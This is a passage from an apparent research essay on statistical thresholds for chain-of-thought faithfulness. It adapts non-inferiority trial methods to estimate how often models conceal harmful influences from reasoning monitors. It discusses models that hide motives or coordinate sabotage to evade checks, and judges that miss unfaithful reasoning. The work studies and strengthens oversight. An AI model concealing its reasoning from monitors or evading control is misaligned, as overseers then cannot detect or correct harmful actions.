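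The trial still gives doctors a good reason to consider doxycycline. The investigators had required it to be significantly safer as well as non-inferior, and it was. Within a year, 18% of patients who started on doxycycline had a severe, life-threatening or fatal reaction to treatment, compared with 36% of those who started on prednisolone. The case for it rests on the sizes of the differences in effectiveness and safety, which a reader can weigh without the 37-point margin. A developer who accepts less faithful reasoning in return for a safety gain elsewhere should likewise have to demonstrate the gain.

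### Deriving a limit from tolerated harm

The FDA's guidance is about whether drugs work and makes no recommendations for non-inferiority studies of safety. For a safety case, a more direct method is to start with the amount of harm people would tolerate and work backwards to a limit on the unfaithfulness rate.

Suppose that a monitor reads every chain of thought and stops the model whenever it discloses a harmful influence. A harmful act then gets through only if the model conceals the influence and the other safeguards, such as checks on its actions, also miss it:

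undetected harmful acts = tasks × rate of harmful influence × unfaithfulness rate × share missed by other safeguards

A hypothetical developer's model does a million tasks a year. Something harmful influences it in 1 task out of 10,000, or 100 a year. The other safeguards miss half of the resulting acts, leaving 50 that only the chain of thought could reveal. If the developer and the people affected would tolerate 5 undetected acts a year, the unfaithfulness rate can be at most 5 out of 50, or 10%.

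If the model does ten million tasks instead, the limit falls to 1%. A model can therefore meet its limit at release and exceed the lower limit a year later just because more people use it. Showing that a model meets a lower limit also takes many more test cases.

The answer is only as good as the premises. Each row below changes one thing in the invented case:

| Change | Highest acceptable unfaithfulness rate |
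|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Ten times as many tasks | 1% |
| Harmful influence in 1 task out of 3,000 | 3% |
| The other safeguards miss every act that the model conceals in its reasoning | 5% |
| The monitor misses 5% of the influences that the model discloses | 5.3% |
| The developer wants a 95% chance of no more than 5 undetected acts | 5.2% |
| The developer accepts only a 1% chance of any undetected act | 0.02% |

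The most doubtful premise is that the safeguards are independent. Multiplying the unfaithfulness rate by one half is right only if the other safeguards miss half of the acts that the model *conceals*, but a developer will usually have measured how many they miss overall. The safeguards may miss more of the concealed acts, because a model that leaves its motive out of its reasoning may also make the act look harmless, and subtle acts are hard to detect by any method.

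Complete dependence only halves the limit in this example, from 10% to 5%, because the other safeguards are weak. The assumption matters far more when a developer claims that they are strong. If the other safeguards miss only 1% of harmful acts, the formula gives 1 undetected act a year even for a model that conceals everything, so the developer would seem to need no limit on unfaithfulness. But if that 1% consists entirely of acts that the model also conceals, the safeguards may miss a much larger share of the concealed acts. The developer should measure that share by testing the other safeguards on cases in which the chain of thought shows no sign of the harmful act.

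The calculation also assumes that the monitor detects the influences that the reasoning discloses. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail even when the reasoning is faithful, because the reasoning or the task is too difficult for it to judge. If the monitor misses 10% of disclosed influences, those misses alone account for all 5 tolerated acts, and no unfaithfulness rate is low enough.

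The rate of harmful influence is also hard to know. Even if a check of 9,000 tasks finds no cases, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4.6, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,000. Using that figure instead of a best guess lowers the limit from 10% to 3%. For drugs, the FDA similarly recommends using the unfavourable ends of two intervals, one for the old drug's effect and one for the new comparison, which is stricter than combining the two uncertainties in one calculation.

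The tolerated number is also an average. If the unfaithfulness rate is exactly 10%, the developer should expect 5 undetected acts a year, but about 38% of years would have 6 or more by chance.

Finally, the formula treats every harmful act as equally bad. Suppose that 90 of the 100 harmful influences lead to minor acts and 10 to serious ones, and that the model conceals 5% of the minor influences and 55% of the serious ones. The overall rate is 10%, so the model just meets the limit even though it conceals more than half of the serious influences. A developer who can distinguish serious cases should set a separate limit for them.

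Even that may not be enough if several small acts can add up to a large one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a model doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work. The argument puts an upper limit on the model's error rate and then has to show that the company can tolerate that many errors. Because the remaining errors could be coordinated actions chosen to evade the developer's checks, the paper assumes that each error has the worst possible outcome and compares the number of errors with the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable result.

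If that smallest number is one, a limit on the rate is nearly useless. In the invented case, keeping the yearly chance of any undetected act to 1% would require an unfaithfulness rate of at most 0.02%, and showing this would take about 15,000 influenced cases with no failures. It may be easier to make each act less dangerous. Buhl and colleagues propose running the research model in an offline data centre and resetting it regularly, which limits how many actions it can coordinate.

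### Fixed limits and comparisons with the previous model

The calculation from tolerated harm gives a fixed limit. Developers more often compare a new model with the previous one, which is easier because it requires no estimate of harm. The margin is then how much worse the new model is allowed to be.

Small accepted losses add up. Suppose that the first model conceals 5% of influences, that each successor is 1 percentage point worse, and that the margin is 2 points. With large enough tests, each successor will usually pass. Using the 50 cases a year in which only the chain of thought could give the model away, the results are:

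| Model | Unfaithfulness rate | Compared with its predecessor | Undetected acts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | – | 2.5 |
| 1st successor | 6% | 1 point worse | 3 |
| 5th successor | 10% | 1 point worse | 5 |
| 10th successor | 15% | 1 point worse | 7.5 |

The tenth successor conceals three times as much as the original, although no single step exceeded the margin. A fixed limit of 10% would have stopped the series at about the fifth successor. Comparing every new model with the original would have stopped it sooner, because the second successor is already 2 points worse.

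Medical statisticians call this drift biocreep, and *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials for Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026) lists it among the problems a trial's design should guard against. If each new drug keeps half of its predecessor's effect and then becomes the standard for the next, the third replacement has only an eighth of the original drug's effect. The FDA makes such a chain difficult by asking for a comparison drug whose effect is well established, preferably in placebo-controlled trials.

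The same margin in percentage points can also matter much more for some models than for others. With a margin of 5 points, if a model conceals 60% of influences, its successor could conceal almost 65%, which makes little practical difference. If a model conceals 2%, its successor could conceal almost 7%, which would more than triple the number of undetected acts. A margin set as a ratio handles the second case better, but it still lets losses accumulate. If each model may conceal a fifth more than the last, ten successive increases raise the rate from 5% to about 31%.

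Fixed limits also have a weakness, because a model can get much worse without reaching them. If the unfaithfulness rate rises from 1% to 7%, the model may still pass with a limit of 10%, but its developer should want to know what happened in training. The two rules work well together because the fixed limit determines whether the model is acceptable, and the comparison gives early warning that something has changed.

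Companies currently report monitorability mostly by comparison with their earlier models. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". These admissions are useful, but without a stated limit, nobody outside the companies can tell how much further monitorability could fall before a company decided not to release a model. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosure attracted considerable scrutiny and that the company released the model anyway, and they conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

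### Proposals for a threshold

We found no proposal from 2025 or 2026 that gives a numerical limit for faithfulness or monitorability, though one may exist. Several proposals come close to requiring such a limit.

In a January 2026 issue brief on monitorability, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using monitorability scores to guide training and design decisions. It gives the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model "slightly" more capable and its reasoning "much more illegible", but it does not define "slightly" or "much more". Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators, including the share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor, but they do not set a pass mark.

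In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks each company to publish what evidence it would need before concluding that a new design does not reduce monitorability, and how it would trade monitorability against performance. A company would struggle to answer well without giving a margin, but Redwood Research does not suggest one.

The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens by proposing that AI companies use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when they try hard to bring out its abilities. Read literally, this requires a success rate of zero, which no finite test can establish. In practice, somebody would have to decide how many undetected successes, out of how many attempts, still count as failing at the tasks. Buhl and colleagues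 make the tolerated error rate an explicit part of the argument in their safety case sketch, but they write it as ε and give it no value.

Nobody has offered a universal number, which is reasonable. The invented developer's limit changed from 10% to 1% when only the amount of use changed, so a threshold that suits one model could be far too loose for another. But a developer with a particular model and use in mind does not have that excuse, and could publish the number of undetected acts it would tolerate and the estimates it used to turn that number into a limit.

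### Objections to margins

An obvious complaint is that margins are arbitrary. Drug companies raised it in 2010, objecting that the FDA's draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version did not provide a new definition.

The complaint is partly right, because no calculation can determine how many harmful acts are tolerable. But a developer who declines to set a margin makes the same judgement without stating it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it in effect judged the decrease in monitorability acceptable. If a developer derives the margin from the harm it would tolerate, critics can at least see what they disagree with. One critic may think that 5 undetected acts are too many, and another that the other safeguards miss far more than half, and an experiment could settle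 the second dispute.

It is harder to answer the objection that the developer benefits from a wide margin. One participant in the discussion of the proposed deployment condition predicts that disputes about whether monitoring is sufficient will always be "strongly biased in favor of deploying", because by then the company has spent a great deal on a finished model that it wants to use. The participant would prefer companies to commit to publishing their results, with a third party approving the methods, since an agreed pass mark would encourage companies to game it.

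That is a real risk, but publication alone leaves the decision with the company. It would be better to let someone else choose the tolerated harm. Doctors who treat the disease had a say in BLISTER through the survey, though their figure did not become the margin. For an AI model, a regulator or another outside body could set the acceptable number of undetected acts, while the developer supplied the number of tasks and the evidence about its other safeguards. Outside evaluators could check those figures. Redwood Research wants third-party experts to see the unredacted results of monitorability tests and run their own experiments, which would give evaluators much of the access they need.

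A developer could also move the margin after seeing the data. If a test ends with an upper confidence bound of 12%, the developer can easily find reasons to set the margin at 15%. When a trial fails to show that a new drug is better, and its investigators choose a non-inferiority margin only after they know the results, the FDA does not count the trial as sufficient evidence of non-inferiority.

The usual safeguard is to register the margin and the planned analysis publicly before the test. The record has to be specific. In the public ISRCTN registry entry for BLISTER, the stated objective mentions only "an accepted non-inferiority margin", which could be any number. Williams and colleagues say they set the 37 points in advance, and their protocol is public. For a faithfulness test, the record should also fix the mix of cues, the definition of disclosure and the rule for counting influenced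 cases, since each of these can change the measured rate and so affect the result as much as a new margin would.

Brom shows how to report this openly, with a table that gives the status of every main claim and separates the preregistered ones from the exploratory ones. The comparisons of the open-weight model with the commercial one fall in between, because Brom wrote down the analysis before the runs but still treats the results as exploratory. Readers can see how much freedom remained to change each analysis when the data came in.

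Registration is weaker protection for AI tests than for drug trials. Recruiting the BLISTER patients took more than four years, but a developer can run a faithfulness test privately in an afternoon, see the result, and then register a margin that the model is sure to meet. The margin would be more credible if the developer registered it before training the model, when nobody could know the result. Registration also doesn't fix a margin that was too wide from the start, as BLISTER's arguably was.

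Accepting a result that narrowly misses the planned margin can be legitimate. The FDA may accept a drug that slightly misses M2, for example if the trial rules out a loss of more than 52% of the old drug's effect when the plan said 50%. It is much less willing to accept a result that doesn't rule out a loss of all of M1, because then the drug may not work at all. A developer whose upper bound is 10.2% when the limit was 10% could make a similar argument, but only after showing separately that serious harm begins at a much higher rate.

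Reporting the tightest margin that the data support, as Ferrara did, removes the temptation to change the margin. For BLISTER it is 26.1 points. A doctor who would accept a loss of up to 30 points can use the result, and one who would accept only 25 can see that the trial narrowly fails to support doxycycline, whatever margin the investigators had chosen. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a rule that the model can fail, and the tightest margin does not provide one. The developer should register a limit in advance and then publish the upper confidence bound, so that people who think the limit is too generous can apply their own.

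## Errors in scoring and the need for known unfaithful cases

Most of the calculations so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge misses half of the undisclosed influences, a model with a true unfaithfulness rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 5%. Running more cases makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

### How blunt measurement favours a claim of absence

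Careless measurement tends to hide differences, so a developer who hopes to find no difference has much less reason to measure carefully than researchers who hope to find one. Suppose an old model conceals 10% of influences and its successor conceals 20%. The judge flags 70% of the unfaithful cases and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones. It then flags 16% of the old model's cases and 22% of the new model's, so a true gap of 10 points looks like a gap of 6. With a margin of 8 points and a large enough sample, the new model would pass a non-inferiority test that it should fail.

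Noisy measurement widens the confidence interval, which makes the test harder to pass, as a small sample does. The dangerous errors are those that shrink the measured difference, because they make the test easier to pass. When the claim is about a single rate, missed cases help the developer by lowering the measured rate, while false flags raise it.

### Assay sensitivity and positive controls

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of ICH E10, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between two drugs demonstrates this ability, but finding them similar does not, because they would also look similar if neither had worked.

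In conditions such as depression and anxiety, well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from a placebo. Assessors can also bias the results. The FDA warns that if they know every patient is receiving a potentially active drug, they may tend to read blood pressures as normal. A language model acting as judge might make a similar mistake if its prompt describes the model under test as well behaved.

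The usual remedy is a three-arm trial, in which some patients receive the new drug, some a placebo and some a drug already known to work. If the known drug does not beat the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new one. A faithfulness test is more like a study meant to show that a drug does not cause some side effect. The FDA says that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it.

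A positive control plays that role in a faithfulness test. The tester can run the full test on a model known to be unfaithful, which checks the cues and the filtering as well as the judge. They can also mix chains of thought known to be unfaithful with the ordinary ones, without telling the judge which they are, and count how many of these the judge flags. Anthropic's paraphrase tests included neither kind of control.

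The FDA also accepts historical evidence of assay sensitivity, which is evidence that similar past trials regularly detected effective drugs. Such evidence is less useful to AI developers because models change every few months, and a judge that caught an older model's omissions may miss a newer model's.

### Three judges and one set of cases

A case can only count as "known to be unfaithful" under some definition, and judges do not all apply the same one. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the 10,276 influenced cases from the 12-model study in three ways. The cheapest was a search for 38 text patterns. A second method sent the cases in which the search found nothing to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the chain of thought treated the cue as a reason for the answer.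 The share of cases that each method labelled faithful was:

| Kind of cue | Pattern search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cues | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| An expert's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A note in the question's metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
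| A stolen answer key | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

With this many cases, the 95% intervals for the overall rates extend less than 1 percentage point either side, but the choice of judge changes the rate by about 13 points. On the same data, a developer with a 20% limit on the unfaithfulness rate would pass easily with the panel (17.4%) and fail badly with Sonnet (30.3%).

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa between the panel method and Sonnet was 0.42 for the grader cue but only 0.06 for the expert's opinion. In the expert cases, the two gave the same label 56.5% of the time, while chance alone would have produced about 54%, given how often each answers "faithful".

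Even the order of the models changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 for faithfulness under the panel method but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

Much of this is disagreement about what "faithful" means. Of the expert-opinion cases, the panel method accepted 883 that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only 2 that the panel method rejected, whereas random mistakes would have been more evenly split. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after a careful analysis it also arrived at B. It mentions the professor but presents the opinion as incidental. Young calls the looser standard "mention" and the stricter one "dependence", and regards both as defensible.

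The two definitions of unfaithfulness are not interchangeable in a safety case. The model in this example switched its answer to B after seeing the professor's opinion. Like the model that copies an answer key and makes up the chemistry, it mentions the cue but probably misreports its reasons, and only the stricter definition counts that as unfaithful. Young recommends reporting the range across judges. This is a good way to warn readers, but a range from 70% to 83% that mixes the two definitions is not a confidence interval for either.

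Judges can also make errors by departing from the definition they are supposed to apply. Young attributes the gap between the judges to their definitions and not to measurement error, which seems too strong. A list of 38 patterns is bound to miss some mentions in unexpected wording. Sonnet accepted one chain of thought as disclosing the metadata because it referred to the "expected format", which is a generous reading under any definition. The study has no human labels, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from mistakes like these.

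### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Once the developer has settled the definition, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly unfaithful cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful cases that it leaves unflagged. If *u* is the true unfaithfulness rate, then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × *u* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *u*)

The first term counts the unfaithful cases that the judge catches, and the second counts its false flags. Solving for *u* gives the correction:

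*u* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to language-model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 60 of 1,000 cases. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 5.1%.

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags faithful and unfaithful cases equally often. In the earlier comparison of two models, the judge's denominator was 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6, which is why a gap of 10 points shrank to 6. The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With a denominator of 0.1, an error of 1 point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate.

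If a judge examines 299 influenced cases and flags none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the flagged rate is just under 1%. With a perfect judge, a developer could claim an unfaithfulness rate below 1%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.7, it misses 30% of unfaithful cases, and the bound on the true rate rises to 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. This calculation assumes a specificity of 1, which is cautious because any false flags would account for part of the flagged rate and so lower the bound on the true rate. A developer therefore needs some estimate of the judge's sensitivity, but not of its specificity, to state a valid bound.

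False flags have the opposite effect and inflate the measured rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 wrongly flags 2% of faithful cases, so a perfectly faithful model would collect about 20 flags in 1,000 cases. The uncorrected upper bound would be about 2.9%. More cases would bring it closer to 2% but not below, so the developer could not use this bound to show that the rate is under 1%, however faithful the model was.

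The correction can remove those false flags, but only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 cases and has a sensitivity of 0.7. If the specificity is exactly 0.98, the corrected upper bound is about 0.4%, well under the limit. If it is 0.985, some of the 200 flags must be genuine, and the bound rises to about 1.1%. Telling 0.98 from 0.985 reliably takes thousands of cases known to be faithful. It would usually be easier for people to reread the 200 flagged cases and discard the mistakes. After that, only the cases the judge missed need a correction.

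### When the judge's accuracy is itself an estimate

In practice, the tester estimates a judge's sensitivity from a calibration set, a collection of cases with trusted labels. The bound has to be wider to account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

Suppose the judge caught 70 of 100 known unfaithful cases and then flagged none of the 299 sampled cases. One simple method splits the 5% risk of error equally between the flagged rate and the sensitivity. At 97.5% confidence for each, the flagged rate is at most 1.23% and the sensitivity is at least 0.60. Dividing the flagged rate by the sensitivity gives an upper bound of about 2.0% on the rate of unfaithful reasoning, with at least 95% confidence overall. If there had been only 10 known cases and the judge had caught 7, the estimated sensitivity would still be 0.7, but its lower limit would fall to 0.35 and the bound would rise to 3.5%.

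For larger counts, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the uncertainty into the pass mark. Let *L* be the limit on the true rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-flag rate, which is one minus specificity. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of *L*′ = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *L*. If the judge labels *n* cases, and the calibration set has *n*₁ unfaithful and *n*₀ faithful cases, the model passes at the 5% level if its flagged rate is below:

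*L*′ − 1.645 × √(*L*′(1 − *L*′)/*n* + *L*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *L*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀)

In one example, the limit on unfaithfulness is 5% and the judge labels 5,000 cases. Its sensitivity is estimated at 0.7 from 100 known unfaithful cases, and its false-flag rate at 2% from 400 known faithful ones. The judge would flag 5.4% of cases from a model at the limit. If the tester knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the pass mark would be 4.9% of cases flagged. Because the accuracy is only an estimate, the pass mark falls to 4.1%, which corresponds to a true unfaithfulness rate of about 3.1%.

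Nearly three quarters of the variance under the square root comes from the false-flag rate, and less than a tenth from the sensitivity. When unfaithfulness is rare, almost every case is faithful, so a small error in the false-flag rate affects almost every case, which is another reason to have people reread the flagged cases.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a normal approximation, which may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using exact bounds in such cases. Resampling, a common alternative, has a similar weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two review comments made the same point. The model's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. The researchers drew new values for both 10,000 times, along with new samples of papers,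 and took the middle 95% of the corrected results. This is reasonable with those numbers, but if a judge makes no mistakes on 20 positive controls, every redrawn sensitivity is also exactly 1. The calculation then includes no uncertainty about sensitivity, even though a sample of 20 leaves a lot of it.

A calibrated judge can give less power than the hand-labelled cases alone, and Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which it gives more. With a limit of 5% and a true rate of 2%, the judge in the example does not meet that condition. Even if it labelled unlimited cases, it would give less power than a plain test on the calibration set. Part of the reason is that a random sample of 500 cases would contain only about ten unfaithful ones, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well. Testers can avoid this problem by making as many positive controls as they need, provided that the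 judge detects them at about the same rate as real unfaithful cases.

### How accurate judges are on labelled cases

Good labels are scarce because nobody can see a model's real reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen, and found more than 300 unfaithful cases. Their final agreement was high, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97, but only after they discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve, which were probably the hardest for a judge too.

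Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful cases that a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Language-model judges generally did best. The best judge's F1 ranged from 79% on biology questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B to 42% on mathematics problems answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations.

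That may be true, but F1 also falls when unfaithful cases become rarer. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 has an F1 of 76% if 40% of cases are unfaithful, and 55% if only 15% are. Since the stronger models were unfaithful less often, part of the drop could be due to this rather than to deception. To correct a flagged rate, a developer needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity rather than its F1.

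Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) labelled cases differently in BonaFide, a benchmark built on tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested two judges on a part of BonaFide that closely resembles a planted-cue test. That part contains 1,016 cases in which a model followed a misleading cue to a wrong answer, and in 889 of them the model did not admit following the cue. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.581 and 0.425.

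Those scores would make the correction useless. A balanced accuracy of 0.581 gives a denominator of about 0.16, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about six. A balanced accuracy of 0.425 gives a negative denominator, which means the judge flagged faithful cases at a higher rate than unfaithful ones. Both judges were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A current frontier model would probably do much better, but a developer should have to show that with labelled cases.

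Wang and colleagues did better on the same cases with a classifier trained on labelled examples, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.88. The classifier uses the internal activations of a small model as it processes the finished text. The chains of thought came from ten other models, so the classifier has no access to what happened inside the model that wrote them, although the paper describes the method as tracing the model's computation.

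Accuracy can also depend heavily on the kind of case. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the FaithCoT-Bench labels separately for right and wrong answers. A GPT-4o-mini judge had an AUROC (the measure Ferrara used, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.830 when the answer was right and 0.679 when it was wrong. The automatic metrics did worse. Several scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on right answers, and none was detectably better than guessing on wrong ones, although the intervals don't rule out a modest effect.

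This matters because 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers (about 52% in an earlier version of the labels). Assuming that every wrong answer came with unfaithful reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the metrics. The experts may have known which answers were wrong when they labelled the reasoning, which would exaggerate the connection.

One popular metric removes steps from the chain of thought and treats a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. It scored 0.349 against the human labels, meaning it tended to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a model that is rationalizing a given answer depends on the text. They also report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that related metrics scored below chance on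 BonaFide.

In many planted-cue tests the cue points to a wrong answer, so every case the cue influences has a wrong answer. The judge in this experiment had no particular cue to look for, so its scores may not carry over to such tests. Still, a tester who measures a judge's sensitivity on right answers could easily overstate its sensitivity on wrong ones. Using one calibration set for several models carries the same risk, because it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each.

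### Whether artificial cases resemble natural ones

Positive controls are easy enough to make. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes language models that were trained to reason badly. The researchers wanted to check whether their metrics detected known faults before using them on ordinary models. In one set-up, a model had the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write out a normal-looking derivation anyway.

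If training a model to reason unfaithfully also makes its writing odd, a judge may flag it for the oddness and then miss unfaithful reasoning that arises naturally. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied models trained to show demographic biases in clinical reasoning and found that the training method affected what an investigator could detect. Training on preferences between pairs of answers kept the models closer to the original than training them to imitate examples did. The researchers recommend checking that a trained model has the intended fault, keeps its general abilities and still writes naturally.

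Angdembay and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial case with the human-labelled ones. For the first kind, they told a model the correct answer and asked for a convincing derivation. For the second, they planted a cue and kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to recognize each kind. Classifiers trained on the instructed cases easily recognized other instructed cases in all seven models, but did no better than chance on the cases that experts had labelled unfaithful.

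Planted cues did somewhat better than instructed rationalizations. For Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers trained on planted cues had an average AUROC of 0.616 on the expert-labelled cases with wrong answers, compared with 0.431 for classifiers trained on instructed rationalizations. For Qwen2.5 7B, cues planted in logic questions gave a weak signal, and those planted in mathematics problems gave no useful one. These results are a reason to prefer planted cues as positive controls, but the evidence is thin because it comes from the activations of two small models, whereas a judge reads only text.

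The expert labels are not a perfect standard either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the "ground truth" in both FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide is still tied to particular tasks and constructions. A judge in a planted-cue test can also be told exactly which influence to look for, an advantage that a monitor lacks. The judge's sensitivity to an unexpected influence, such as a bias the model picked up in training, is probably lower.

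A developer can allow for this by reporting the lowest detection rate at which the claim still holds. With no flags in 299 cases and a limit of 5%, the claim holds as long as the judge catches at least one in five natural unfaithful cases. If the judge caught 70% of the positive controls, the claim could hold even if natural cases were much harder to catch. With a limit of 1%, the same result supports the claim only if the judge catches practically every natural unfaithful case.

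## How many cases a bounded claim needs

The cheapest way to support a claim that unfaithful reasoning is rare is to run enough influenced cases that an unacceptable model would almost never get through without a failure. If the cases are independent and the true unfaithfulness rate is *p*, then *n* cases all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer picks *n* so that a model exactly at the limit *L* has at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

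(1 − *L*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *L*)

For a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.9957/0.01005, or 298.1, so the developer needs 299 clean cases.

### The rule of three

When *L* is small, ln(1 − *L*) is about −*L*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the required number of cases is about 3/*L*. Conversely, after *n* clean cases, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three and usually credit it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, tell surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves.

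For 20 clean cases, the approximation gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 13.9%. Above 30 cases, according to *The First Positive* (2022), the two agree to the nearest percentage point. But the 3 applies only if the whole 5% risk of error is assigned to the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval assigns only 2.5% to it, so the 3 becomes about 3.7 and a limit of 1% needs 368 clean cases.

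A very low bound can still be too high to be useful. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 results, which puts its false-positive rate at no more than about 0.023%. The condition is so rare that, at this rate, only 1.7% of positive results would be genuine, compared with all of them if the rate were zero.

### Why a clean record is a poor pass rule

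The 299-case plan rarely passes a bad model, but it also fails most good ones. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 299 cases without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model needs a true rate of about 0.075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit. That ratio is about the same for any low limit, because it depends only on the 5% chance that a model at the limit passes and the 80% chance wanted for a good model.

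A developer can give good models a better chance by running more cases and allowing some failures. Each plan in this table gives a model at the 1% limit at most a 5% chance of passing:

| Failures allowed | Cases | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 0.2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

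So 80% power for a model at half the limit takes nearly 2,000 cases, more than six times as many as the clean-record plan.

For planning, a normal approximation saves working through the binomial distribution for every possible plan. If *p* is the rate the developer expects, the number of cases for a 5% test with 80% power is about:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*L*(1 − *L*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))/(*L* − *p*)]²

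The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of passing a model at the limit, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With *L* = 1% and *p* = 0.5%, the formula gives 1,990 cases, close to the exact 1,941. The denominator matters most because it shrinks as the expected rate approaches the limit, making the required number of cases very large.

| Limit | Clean cases needed | Cases for 80% power if the true rate is half the limit |
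|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 380 |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 200,000 |

The developer has to fix the number of cases and the number of allowed failures together, before the test. Running more cases without allowing more failures makes a good model less likely to pass. The one with a 0.5% rate gets through 400 cases without a failure only 13% of the time. Switching plans midway makes it easier for a bad model to pass. Suppose a developer finds one failure in 299 cases and then continues to 473 under the one-failure plan. Each plan is valid on its own, but switching gives a model at the limit two chances, and it passes 7.6% of the time.

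### Comparing two conditions

Comparisons usually need many more cases than a limit on a single rate, because both sides of the comparison are uncertain. Take two separate groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a margin *m*, and a true loss of *d*. The number of cases in each group for a non-inferiority test is about:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*m* − *d*)²

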